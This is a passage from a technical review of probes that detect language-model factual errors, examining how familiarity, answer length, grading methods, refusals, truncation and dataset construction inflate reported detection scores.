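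They then strengthened the unknown-entity feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which made the model refuse nearly every question about unknown entities and could also make it refuse a question about a well-known player. Strengthening the known-entity feature led the model to invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The unknown-entity feature also reduced attention to the name in later parts of the model, which suggests how it could interfere with recall.

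Ferrando and colleagues call this a possible form of self-knowledge but note that it may be specific to factual recall. Their labels can't separate fame from knowledge, because a model usually knows more about famous entities. They searched separately for a feature that predicts wrong answers and found a different one, which is active on text about undisclosed or uncertain information. It predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.73.

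A model can recognize a name while knowing few facts about it. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four Polish Bielik models to describe athletes in one sentence. Before the answer began, a probe separated 42 famous athletes from 42 obscure ones almost perfectly in every model, with an AUROC of at least 0.998. Yet the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) got all five of its descriptions right for none of the 42 famous athletes under strict grading, and for only 6 under lenient grading. The largest model (11 billion) did so for 19 and 33.

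Famous and unknown entities are easy to tell apart, so Brzezinka's follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), used 1,200 real Polish people and cities, grouped into ten bands by page views, and 240 invented names. Brzezinka trained a probe to separate the top three bands from the invented names, then checked whether its score rose with page views among the real ones. The rank correlation between score and page views was between 0.28 and 0.57 in seven models that were built for Polish or given extra training on it, and at most 0.11 in five Gemma 4 and Qwen3 models. Further training on Polish text appeared to raise the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another. The entities and their page views were the same throughout, so the signal depends on what each model was trained on.

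### Errors about familiar subjects

Cheang and colleagues examined the errors that a familiarity signal is likely to miss. They took 12,293 facts from Wikidata about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. They then had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete prompts such as "The name of the father of [person] is". The example of Obama and Chicago is only an illustration, since the data contain no birthplaces.

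To sort the errors, they blocked attention from the person's name and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities shifted, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. They classed an error as association-driven if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unconnected to the subject otherwise. The last two columns give each class's share of Llama's outputs in the lowest and highest of three popularity bins.

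| Output | Llama | Mistral | Lowest bin | Highest bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 3,354 | 5% | 52% |
| Association-driven error | 1,406 | 1,284 | 1% | 14% |
| Unconnected error | 7,381 | 7,655 | 94% | 34% |

Association-driven errors make up about 1% of all errors in the lowest popularity bin and 29% in the highest. If people mostly ask about well-known subjects, such errors will be a larger share of the errors they encounter than of the overall error count.

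Cheang and colleagues then tested how well several predictors separated each class of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama:

| Predictor | Unconnected errors | Association-driven errors |
|---|---|---|
| Page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Probe on the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |

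Page views alone reach 0.87 on unconnected errors, so fame could account for most of the best probe's 0.93. On association-driven errors, page views are useless and the probes are much weaker. Mistral shows the same pattern, with the last-token probe reaching 0.92 on unconnected errors and 0.63 on association-driven ones. The paper's two tables give different Mistral figures for page views and for the probe on the person's name, so those figures need checking before they are quoted.

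Part of this pattern follows from how Cheang and colleagues defined the classes. An association-driven error is one in which the name influences the output more than it does in an average correct answer. A detector that reads this influence will therefore group such errors with correct answers and separate the unconnected errors from both. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for attention, but it probably affects the last token too, because information about the person reaches that token through attention.

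The threshold also applies only to errors, so an error with a small shift counts as unconnected while a correct answer with the same shift stays in the correct class. A fairer test would split the correct answers at the same threshold, then check whether a probe can separate right from wrong among outputs that depend strongly on the name.

Cheang and colleagues offer some checks that don't repeat the labelling step. In one, corrupting the hidden states of the name itself had a large effect on both correct answers and association-driven errors. But these checks still use the same classes, so researchers who defined association differently provide better support.

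In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small models on the biographies of 10,000 invented people and controlled how often a surname determined an attribute such as birth city. As the link grew stronger, probes and other detectors got worse at finding errors. They then tested GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. For each question, they divided the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the entity in the question and the entity in the answer by the number that mention at least one of them. On the fifth of questions with the highest ratios, most detectors did barely better than chance. Detectors therefore do seem to struggle with errors driven by association, though the exact AUROCs in Cheang and colleagues' study depend on that study's threshold.

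### Popular but wrong answers

Wrong answers can also be familiar. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born. In roughly 40 to 70% of its errors, depending on the dataset, ChatGPT named something more popular than the correct answer. In 20 to 40%, it named something that appears with the subject in more Wikipedia articles than the correct answer does. For example, a model might give a film's producer instead of its director.

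They conclude that wrong answers tend to be more popular than correct ones or more closely associated with the subject, but their medians for films don't support this. ChatGPT's wrong directors had a median of 5 sitelinks and appeared with the film in a median of 2 articles, compared with 21 and 5 for the correct directors. The popularity claim fits much better for basketball, where wrong answers had a median of 186 sitelinks and correct ones 75. Only about 13% of the wrong birthplaces were distinct, so ChatGPT was mostly repeating the same few cities.

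Ni and colleagues' results on confidence are more worrying for anyone using a probe. Among ChatGPT's wrong answers, confidence rose with the number of articles linking the subject and the answer, even after they controlled for the popularity of each. The partial rank correlation was 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs, but only 0.04 for basketball. A post-answer probe that reads confidence could thus rate a wrong answer as correct because many articles link it to the subject. The article count can also help catch errors, because correct answers usually have even stronger links to the subject. Adding it to a classifier that used only the model's confidence raised the average AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877.

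### Whether familiarity counts as knowledge

A probe that reads only familiarity probably shouldn't be described as detecting what the model knows. It responds to the subject of a question rather than the particular fact, so it would give the same score to a question about Obama's birthday and a question about his grandmother's school. Page views provide much of the same information without access to the model. Familiarity also fails to flag confident errors about famous people, where a warning might be most useful.

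However, popularity is a cause of knowledge, unlike the length of a question or its yes/no format. Someone who says "I've never heard of her, so I probably can't tell you where she was born" is reasoning sensibly about their own knowledge. Psychologists have long studied this sort of judgment as the "feeling of knowing". Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter argued in 1992 that this feeling initially depends on familiarity with the terms of the question, not with the answer. If familiarity counts as part of human self-knowledge, excluding it from a model's seems arbitrary. Removing everything that page views can predict might then remove some of the self-knowledge a researcher hopes to find.

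The signal can also contain more than public popularity. Brzezinka's comparison of models before and after Polish training suggests that it reflects each model's own exposure. In Qwen3-14B and Bielik-11B, the familiarity score also improved predictions of error after controlling for page views and domain. The Qwen3-14B result is weaker evidence because that model was mostly correct about only 7 of 240 entities. Brzezinka also says that for Bielik-11B, the probe was better than page views at choosing which questions to answer, with scores of 0.662 and 0.606 respectively. But a lower score is better on that measure, so the reported figures favor page views.

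Familiarity can also affect whether a model answers. Brzezinka shifted the hidden states of Gemma-4-12B along a familiarity direction. Shifting toward "unfamiliar" raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%, and shifting toward "familiar" cut refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero. Brzezinka applied the shift at every token, so the result doesn't show that the model normally uses familiarity this way. The largest Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM models in the study never refused, even though probes could detect familiarity in their hidden states.

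Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the claim that a model can tell how much it knows about a subject with the claim that it can tell whether a particular answer is right. Familiarity is a crude form of self-knowledge about subjects, since it can indicate that the model has little information about one. It is still a shortcut for judging a particular answer, because the signal would be the same if the answer were wrong.

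### Tests that separate familiarity from knowledge of a fact

The simplest test controls for popularity by pairing each correct answer with an incorrect answer to the same kind of question about a subject with similar page views. The measure is how often the probe scores the correct answer higher. A probe that reads only popularity should do so in about half the pairs.

Cheang and colleagues nearly ran this test without intending to. Page views had an AUROC of 0.48 for separating their association-driven errors from correct answers, so the people in the two groups were about equally popular. The probe on the last token still reached 0.69, which suggests it read something besides fame. It might have read the relation, if Llama is better at naming spouses than dates of birth, or the stronger influence of the name, which defines these errors. Page views are also an imperfect proxy for familiarity,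 so matching on them leaves some differences. Matching on the probability the model assigns to the name would be stricter.

Another option is to train and test the probe within a narrow band of popularity. Retraining matters because a probe trained on the full range may rely mostly on familiarity and miss weaker signals. Among the 42 famous athletes in the first Bielik study, probes predicted correctness with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.93, depending on the model and the grading threshold. This range excludes cases with fewer than eight right or eight wrong answers. The 0.93 came from the largest model, which was wrong about only nine athletes. Brzezinka calls this result suggestive, because picking the best layer can produce AUROCs above 0.7 from shuffled labels even with twice as many names. Kazei's test on obscure questions was also small, and its probe did slightly worse than simple features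 of the wording.

The strictest test compares a model's answers to several questions about the same person, which holds the person's fame constant. For example, the model may correctly name someone's spouse but not their mother. Some relations are easier than others, so the probe also has to beat a baseline that uses only the relation. The probe has to read a token that comes after both the name and the relation. In "Barack Obama was born in", the hidden state at "Obama" is the same whatever comes next, so a probe there can't distinguish one relation from another. If the probe can predict which facts about a person the model will get right, and does so better than the baseline, familiarity with the person can't be the explanation.

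## Answer length, answer type, refusals and grading errors

Comparing facts about the same person rules out fame as an explanation, but it can't correct bad labels. A probe can learn to predict a grader's mistakes, just as it can learn to predict the errors caused by ParaRel's incomplete answer key. Many of the known grading mistakes involve the length of the answer.

An answer's length can predict its grade for two reasons. Wrong answers are often longer, because models tend to hedge, add detail or work for longer when a question is hard. Length is then useful evidence of an error, although anyone can measure it without access to the model. Some graders also mark long answers wrong regardless of their content, and in those cases length predicts only the grader's mistakes.

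### Wrong answers are often longer

The clearest evidence that response length predicts errors comes from tests in which grading does not depend on length. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, graded eight open models by comparing only the final number or option letter with the answer key. Length alone predicted errors with an AUROC between 0.757 and 0.965 on open-ended mathematics and between 0.521 and 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Competition problems vary widely in difficulty, and models write more on the hard ones. The effect can be weak. *Pinocchio* (2026), which estimates confidence without access to a model's internals, reports an AUROC of only 0.566 for response length.

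Features that look more meaningful than length may still be measuring it. The number of expressions such as "maybe" and "wait" predicted Qwen3-8B's errors on one mathematics set with an AUROC of 0.807. After Althoubi removed the linear effect of length, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly below chance.

Hidden-state methods can have the same problem. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) tested three reasoning models on four benchmarks. Answer length alone predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.686, almost the same as the 0.688 of a method that uses labeled data to find a direction in the hidden states. They then sorted the answers into ten groups by length and compared right and wrong answers only within each group. The AUROC fell to 0.524 for length and 0.633 for the hidden-state method. The hidden states therefore carried some information about correctness beyond length,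 but much less than the original score suggested.

A model may write more because it doesn't know an answer. Comparing answers of equal length then discards some of the signal a researcher is looking for, so it is best to report the score within length groups alongside the ordinary score, not in place of it.

### How word overlap fails a correct answer

Many papers have graded answers with ROUGE-L, a score designed for evaluating summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the model's answer and the reference answer, allowing gaps. If that sequence has L words, the answer n words and the reference m words, the usual version of the score is

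F1 = 2L / (n + m).

A common rule marks an answer correct if it scores at least 0.3. These examples come from *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak and colleagues, 2025), and the scores follow from the formula.

| Reference | Model's answer | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1813 | "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." | 2/13 = 0.15 | wrong |
| 24 episodes | "23 episodes." | 2/4 = 0.50 | correct |

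Both grades are mistaken. When the reference is a single word, a correct answer fails as soon as it reaches six words.

A made-up dataset shows how grading errors that depend on length can affect a probe's score. Suppose a model gives 500 short answers and 500 long ones, and half of each are right. Length is then unrelated to correctness, and its true AUROC is 0.5. But suppose the grader judges the short answers perfectly and marks every long one wrong. It marks 250 answers correct, all of them short, and 750 wrong, of which 500 are long. If each answer marked correct is compared with each answer marked wrong, a predictor that always prefers short answers ranks the one marked correct higher in two thirds of the pairs and ties in the rest, so its measured AUROC is 0.83. A probe that had learned only to recognize long answers would get the same score.

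### Replacing ROUGE with a language-model judge

Janiak and colleagues measured how much the scores of published detection methods depend on this kind of grading. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer between 3,600 and 4,200 questions from each of NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD (without its passages). They graded each answer both with ROUGE-L and by asking GPT-4o-mini whether it was correct.

None of the detectors was a trained probe. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, and semantic entropy measures how much ten sampled answers differ in meaning. EigenScore and effective rank measure how spread out the hidden states are. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral on NQ-Open when the prompt contained no example answers.

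| Detector | ROUGE-L grades | Judge's grades |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Under ROUGE-L grading, counting tokens beat every other method. ROUGE-L accepted only 7.8% of Mistral's answers, while the judge accepted 39.0%, so ROUGE-L rejected at least four fifths of the answers the judge marked correct. EigenScore had a correlation of 0.89 with answer length for Mistral, which probably explains much of its original score.

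The paper's headline figure, a drop of "up to 45.9%", is miscalculated. Perplexity's score fell from 0.852 to 0.584, a drop of 31%, but the paper divided the difference by the lower score instead of the original one. The conclusion that scores fall steeply for all methods is also too broad. For Llama, average scores for perplexity and semantic entropy rose slightly under the judge, apparently because Llama's answers were shorter and ROUGE-L graded them more accurately.

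Length was still a fairly good predictor when the judge graded the answers. When the prompt included five example answers, the length of a single answer averaged 0.693 for Mistral, about the same as EigenScore (0.694) and well above perplexity (0.635), though below semantic entropy (0.732). For Llama it averaged 0.671 and scored below all three. Janiak and colleagues report stronger results for the variation in length across ten sampled answers, which reached 0.751 for Llama. This isn't a pure length baseline, because answers that differ in length often differ in content too.

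### Errors shared by the detector and the grader

Grading errors don't always favor one detector over another. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out when they do. Let p be the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and q the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. If the grader's errors have nothing to do with the detector's scores, their equation simplifies to

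measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5)(p + q − 1).

With p at 0.95 and q at 0.85, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would have a measured AUROC of 0.74. Every detector's AUROC shrinks toward 0.5 by the same factor, so their order stays the same. If the grader's errors depend on something the detector also picks up, such as length, the formula no longer applies and the measured AUROC can be too high or too low. In the made-up dataset above, the formula gives 0.5 for length, but the measured value was 0.83.

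Santilli and colleagues then compared seven graders, using four models and four question sets. Four people checked 450 of the answers. The table shows how well some of the graders agreed with the four people, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Grader | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.5 | 0.00 |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 |
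| ROUGE-L recall | 0.71–0.75 |
| AlignScore | 0.82–0.87 |
| Language-model judge | 0.80–0.85 |
| Another person | 0.83–0.86 |

ROUGE-L recall divides the number of matched words by the length of the reference alone, so extra words in an answer don't lower the score. But an answer that lists several candidates would also count as correct, as long as one is right. Length-only baselines did well under most of the word-overlap graders but came last under the judge and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts agree.

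This study also included two trained probes, which give the most direct evidence that a biased grader produces a biased probe. Both were logistic regressions on the hidden state of the answer's last token. Scores from the probe trained on ROUGE-L grades had a rank correlation of −0.7 with answer length, while scores from the probe trained on the judge's grades had a correlation of zero. The hidden states contained the same information in both cases, so the labels determined whether the probe learned length.

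A language-model judge can still grade answers wrongly. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) compared seven judges with human labels on 900 answers. One prompt had the judge look for claims that the reference didn't support, and another had it decide whether the answer was factually correct. The two prompts can give different results when a correct answer adds a true detail that a short reference omits. Of the 147 Mistral-7B answers that people had marked correct, GPT-5.4 rejected 144 with the first prompt and 40 with the second. Claude Opus 4.7 was much less sensitive to the wording and rejected 28 and 24.

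This is still largely a bias against longer answers. When Valjakka and colleagues removed the elaborations and used the first prompt again, the share of correct answers marked wrong fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. A probe trained on such grades could learn to detect elaboration, even if the researchers accurately reported that a strong language model did the grading.

### Reading length before the answer exists

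A probe applied before the model answers could still use answer length, because the model's hidden states already contain information about how long its answer will be. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on the prompt's last token to predict the number of tokens in the response. On ordinary question sets, the probe's average error was 0.57 to 0.88 times the error from always guessing the dataset's median length. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average error was 117 tokens with the probe and 204 with guessing on MMLU-Pro, and 44 and 58 on TriviaQA.

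Some of this information is available from the prompt alone. On grade-school mathematics problems, a regression on the prompt's length and words achieved about half of the probe's improvement. The rest may reflect the model's own style or how it is likely to approach the problem. The study's prompt asked for step-by-step solutions even to trivia questions, so the result may not hold for answers of a few words.

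A pre-answer probe could therefore score well by predicting that an answer will be long, wherever long answers tend to be graded wrong. Nobody has shown how often published probes do this. A length probe trained on the same hidden states would be a fairer baseline than the answer's actual length, which isn't available to a pre-answer probe. The comparison would use how well the length probe's predictions separate right answers from wrong ones.

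Some papers check for length with a partial correlation instead. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, studied a confidence score based on how concentrated the model's probabilities are when it chooses the first meaningful token of its answer. Across three models and two question sets, the score's correlation with answer length ranged from −0.11 to −0.25. They then controlled for correctness. If s is the score, l the length and c the correctness label, the partial correlation is

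r(s,l given c) = [r(s,l) − r(s,c) · r(l,c)] / √[(1 − r(s,c)²)(1 − r(l,c)²)].

On PopQA, this reduced the correlation to between −0.02 and −0.04. On TriviaQA, the correlation was still about −0.18 for Llama and −0.17 for Mistral. Gabriel and Wang conclude that correctness explains most of the relationship with length, which seems right for PopQA but not for two of the three models on TriviaQA.

The weak raw correlations had already made it unlikely that the score just measures length, and the check adds good evidence against it. The check doesn't measure how well the score predicts correctness among answers of similar length. Swapping l and c in the formula would do that, as would comparing answers within length groups, as Braun and colleagues did. The length groups are safer because the formula captures only linear relationships and answer lengths are often heavily skewed.

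### Answer type

The Mintaka results showed that a model's accuracy can differ between yes/no answers, names and numbers. A post-answer probe can detect the type from the answer. It can also detect a mismatch, such as a name given in reply to a question about a date, which is a real error but would be obvious to any reader.

Graders can treat answer types differently as well. Dates and numbers usually have one-word references, while people's names usually have two or three words. Suppose a model correctly answers one question with "The war ended in the year 1945" and another with "The president at that time was Franklin Delano Roosevelt". With references of "1945" and "Franklin Delano Roosevelt", ROUGE-L gives the first answer 0.25 and the second 0.50, so at a threshold of 0.3 the date is marked wrong and the name correct. A probe could predict these grades by telling dates from names.

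Types with few possible answers also limit how high a probe can score, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. Althoubi derives the limit for a model that either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the options. If its accuracy is a and the chance of a lucky guess is c, it knows the answer to a share K = (a − c)/(1 − c) of the questions. No signal from the model can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so the highest possible AUROC is

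K/a + (1 − K)c/(2a).

Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6% of the questions correctly on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science test with four options per question. By this formula, 53% of its correct answers were lucky guesses, and the limit on AUROC is 0.735. Agreement among its sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.605, which is less poor when compared with that limit than with a perfect score of 1. Llama-3-8B answered 72.8% of Mintaka's yes/no questions correctly, which would put the limit there at about 0.81. These limits are approximate because real models often have partial knowledge, but they show why a probe's AUROC on yes/no questions isn't comparable with its AUROC on questions answered with a name.

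### Refusals

Many datasets count a refusal as a wrong answer. Janiak and colleagues, for example, used a judge that labelled responses "correct", "incorrect" or "refuse", and they treated refusals as hallucinations. A response such as "I don't have enough information to answer this question" contains no false claim, and a probe can detect it without reading what the model knows.

If refusals make up a share r of all responses marked wrong, a predictor that recognizes only refusals has an AUROC of 0.5 + r/2. With five examples in the prompt, Llama answered 18.3% of the 4,150 SQuAD questions correctly and refused 924. Refusals were therefore about 27% of its "wrong" answers, and detecting them alone would give an AUROC of 0.64. On the same responses, semantic entropy scored 0.741 and answer length 0.687. Refusals may explain part of the score for length, because they tend to be longer than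 the one- or two-word answers in the examples.

The prompt can greatly change the number of refusals. On NQ-Open, adding the examples raised Llama's refusals from 139 to 692, although none of the examples was a refusal. Without examples, Mistral refused only 2 of the 3,842 TriviaQA questions. Two probes trained on "correctness" may therefore learn quite different tasks, even when the questions are the same.

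Refusals can still be relevant to self-knowledge, since a model may decline because it lacks the answer. A pre-answer probe that predicts refusals might be detecting an internal signal of ignorance, or it might be detecting a habit from training, such as declining certain topics. In either case it predicts whether the model will answer rather than whether its answer will be right, so studies should report the two results separately. If refusals are removed, the probe's score applies only to the questions the model answered.

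### Answers cut off by the token limit

Researchers usually limit how many tokens a model can produce. If the model reaches the limit before stating its answer, a grader that looks for a final answer will mark the response wrong, even if the model was about to answer correctly.

Merzouk and colleagues report that, with a limit of 1,024 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B ran out of room on less than 0.5% of responses to grade-school mathematics problems, 14% of the test responses on MMLU-Pro, 16% on the harder MATH set and 31% on a collection of long reasoning problems. They excluded these responses, as did Braun and colleagues. If a researcher marked them wrong instead, the label would partly reflect whether the response exceeded the limit, which a pre-answer probe could predict from the length information in the hidden state.

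The refusal formula also applies to truncated responses. If 16% of responses hit the limit and the grader marks half of all responses wrong, including all the truncated ones, truncated responses make up 32% of the wrong ones. A predictor that detects only truncation would then have an AUROC of 0.66. Excluding truncated responses avoids this but tends to remove the hardest problems, so raising the limit is better. Even with a limit of 32,768 tokens, Althoubi found some responses that the grader couldn't match to any option. These were longer than average, especially for the Gemma models, and were counted as wrong, which inflated the score for length on multiple-choice questions.

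### Checking a dataset before trusting the probe

Most of these checks need only the saved responses and grades. The order matters, because truncated responses and refusals would distort the later steps.

1. **Truncation.** Count the responses that reached the token limit, separately for each dataset. Run those questions again with a higher limit. If some still don't finish, report how many there are and give the probe's AUROC with and without them.
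2. **Refusals.** Label them as a third category. Report the refusal rate and the probe's AUROC on attempted answers only. If the probe is meant to predict refusals too, score that as a separate task.
3. **Hand grading.** Decide first whether a correct answer with a false extra detail counts as correct. Then draw 50 responses at random from each of four groups: short and marked correct, short and marked wrong, long and marked correct, long and marked wrong. Grade them without seeing the original marks and compare the error rates for short and long answers. With 50 per group, an error rate of 10% has a margin of about 8 points either way, which is enough to find a bias as large as ROUGE-L's but not a subtle one.
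4. **Length.** Report the AUROC of answer length alone on the probe's test questions, then the probe's AUROC within groups of similar length. For a pre-answer probe, add the baseline that uses length predicted from the same hidden states.
5. **Answer type.** Compare correct answers only with incorrect answers of the same type, and average the results, weighting each type by its number of correct–incorrect pairs. A predictor that knows only the type will score exactly 0.5 on this measure. Types with only a handful of right or wrong answers need wide error bars or should be left out.

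## Answer text that gives the label away

Other features of an answer's text, besides its length and type, can predict the label. The problem gets much worse when the probed model did not write the answers. In *HaluEval* (2023), ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers, following instructions to hallucinate, and a filter then kept the ones that looked hardest to detect. To avoid collecting and grading another model's own answers, a researcher can feed it these answers as though it had written them, save the hidden states and train a probe to tell right from wrong. But an answer written to be wrong tends to differ in style from an ordinary attempt to answer, and a probe can learn that difference.

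### Who wrote the answer

Teacher forcing means feeding a model a fixed text instead of letting it generate its own. This is harmless in itself, because feeding a model the same tokens it produced earlier, after the same prompt, gives the same hidden states apart from rounding errors. The source of the text matters much more. A model's own answers contain the mistakes it really makes, while a probe on another model's answers measures whether the first model can recognize another model's errors. Answers written to be wrong contain deliberate errors, in whatever style the instructions produced.

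Faithful and hallucinated answers can differ greatly in style even when the same model writes both. In *PHANTOM*, Ji, Seyler and colleagues (2025) built a set of questions about US company filings, for which Llama-3.3-70B wrote both kinds of answer. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) compared 15,443 pairs of these answers and found that the hallucinated ones averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. The shortest hallucinated answer had 28 words and the median faithful answer 25, so a rule that accepts anything under 28 words would accept more than half of the faithful answers and none of the hallucinated ones. The published quartiles imply that length alone separates the two kinds with an AUROC of at least about 0.69.

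People wrote the answers in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and these answers have a style too. *Judging by the Cover* trained a logistic regression on six simple features of an answer, including its word count, its negations and how much it hedges. It separated true answers from false ones with an AUROC of 0.715 without seeing the question. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) got 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version with a small decision tree, also without the question, and advises against using that version or HaluEval. Some tricks that work on multiple choice depend on seeing all the options together. TruthfulQA's creators explain in *New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA* that several wrong options may paraphrase each other, so picking the odd one out works better than guessing. A probe that reads one answer at a time can't compare options,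 but it can still use all six surface features.

Near-perfect scores on such datasets should therefore raise suspicion. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of at least 0.997 on HaluEval's questions for every probe it tested, on three models. A measure of how widely the models spread their attention in the first layer reached 0.866 to 0.941. The first layer has barely begun to process the text, so this measure seems more likely to pick up length or wording than to detect a false claim. Methods based on sampling several answers scored at chance, but this may be weak evidence against them. A method that uses only the model's own samples gives the same score to the right and the wrong written answer to a question, which guarantees an AUROC of 0.5.

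### A text control that scores 0.98

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tried to measure how much of the field's progress comes from such artifacts. They compared 22 detection methods on six datasets, using 12 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran all 22 methods only on Llama-3.3-70B, and ran a few of them on two datasets for the other 11 models. They describe four of the datasets as teacher-forced: HaluEval, TruthfulQA, a medical set called MedHallu and a set of legal questions. They describe the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, as "live generation", meaning the model answers freely and someone grades the answer afterwards.

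Their control compares the words of two answers:

s = cos(tfidf(wrong answer), tfidf(reference answer)).

The cosine is 1 if the two answers use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. The table gives AUROCs for this control and two supervised probes on Llama-3.3-70B. SAPLMA is a version of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier that reads the last token at one layer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's DRIFT reads how the hidden state changes between four layers.

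| Dataset | Text control | SAPLMA | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Legal questions | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| MedHallu | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth | – | 0.46 | 0.47 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that much of the reported progress comes from how researchers built these datasets, and that supervised probes find a genuine signal on HaluBench, where both probes averaged about 0.88 across the 12 models. They report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth.

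Their most persuasive result, which doesn't depend on the control, is that DRIFT fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when they repeated the HaluEval test with answers the model generated itself. Style may not account for the whole drop, though. A model may easily recognize a falsehood that ChatGPT invented but miss its own errors, because those were plausible enough for it to generate.

The control is weak because it uses the reference answer, whereas a probe is normally given one answer and nothing to compare it with. ROUGE-L grades an answer by comparing it with a reference, so a score of 0.98 shows that HaluEval's wrong answers use different words from the right ones, as expected, but not that they have a recognizable style. The printed formula also gives one number for each pair of answers, while an AUROC needs a score for every right answer and every wrong one. Presumably the control compares each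 answer with the reference, in which case a right answer identical to its reference scores the maximum of 1.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu defend the control by saying that the four teacher-forced datasets put both answers in the prompt, where the model could compare them. But the experimenter chooses the prompt, and could include HaluEval's answers one at a time. A fairer control would be trained on the text of single answers without any reference, as with the six features on TruthfulQA.

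Some of the numbers also need explaining. SAPLMA scored only 0.54 on HaluEval, although a supervised probe should pick up an obvious artifact and similar probes reached 0.997 in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*. DRIFT's score on HaluEval is 0.96 in the main results, 0.91 in a table of checks and 0.64 in a table of transfer between datasets. The control scores 0.77 on HaluBench in the results but about 0.50 in a diagram. The claim about RAGTruth conflicts with the main results, which list one method at 0.78 and another at 0.39.

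The RAGTruth test was also small, using 500 responses, 153 of them hallucinated. If a fifth of the responses formed the test set, as the paper's description implies, a useless probe would score between about 0.38 and 0.62 by chance, so a modest signal could easily go unnoticed.

### Where the "live" answers came from

The papers that introduced RAGTruth and HaluBench don't support the label "live generation". Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected responses for *RAGTruth* from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B-Instruct and three Llama 2 chat models, and human annotators marked the unsupported passages. None of those six models is among the 12 that Hussain and Kantarcioglu probed. The probed models therefore either read other models' answers or wrote new answers to which the human labels didn't apply. In either case, the poor scores are weak evidence about whether a model's hidden states reveal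 its own errors.

*SIRIN* (2026) is more open about the same problem. It runs RAGTruth's responses through Qwen3-4B because, it explains, the original models' states were unavailable. For SQuAD 2.0, it uses answers that Qwen3-4B wrote itself, and its probes reached an AUROC of up to 0.784 on them. Two methods that judge the text did better. A fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-4B reached 0.870, and GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.846 without any training on the task.

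RAGTruth could still provide a proper test. It contains 2,965 responses from each of six models, four of which have public weights. A researcher could probe Llama-2-7B-chat on its own responses. Annotators found hallucinations in 1,832 of them.

HaluBench is further from live generation. Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues built it from six sources (*Lynx*, 2024). For four of them, GPT-4o edited correct answers to make minimally different wrong ones. The other two are RAGTruth and HaluEval. HaluEval, the dataset where the text control scored highest, supplied 10,000 of HaluBench's roughly 15,000 examples, or about two thirds. Unless Hussain and Kantarcioglu chose their 500 examples unusually, about 330 of them came from HaluEval.

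This undermines the contrast between contaminated and clean datasets. The AUROC of 0.91 on HaluBench comes largely from deliberately written wrong answers, though it might still reflect an ability to detect when an answer contradicts a document.

### Hiding the question and the document

A more direct test removes what the probe is supposed to check the answer against. Magata and Shimomura (2026), in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, did this for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents supplied with the question. They ran the probed model on three inputs: the answer alone, the question with the answer, and the question with the document and the answer. A probe that checks whether the document supports the answer should do badly on the first two.

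On PHANTOM, a probe with the full input reached 0.97, and the answer alone accounted for 80.6% of the signal above the baseline. These scores are areas under the precision–recall curve, not AUROCs. On that measure, a random predictor scores b, the share of examples in the class it is trying to detect, and the share of the signal is

(answer-only score − b) / (full score − b).

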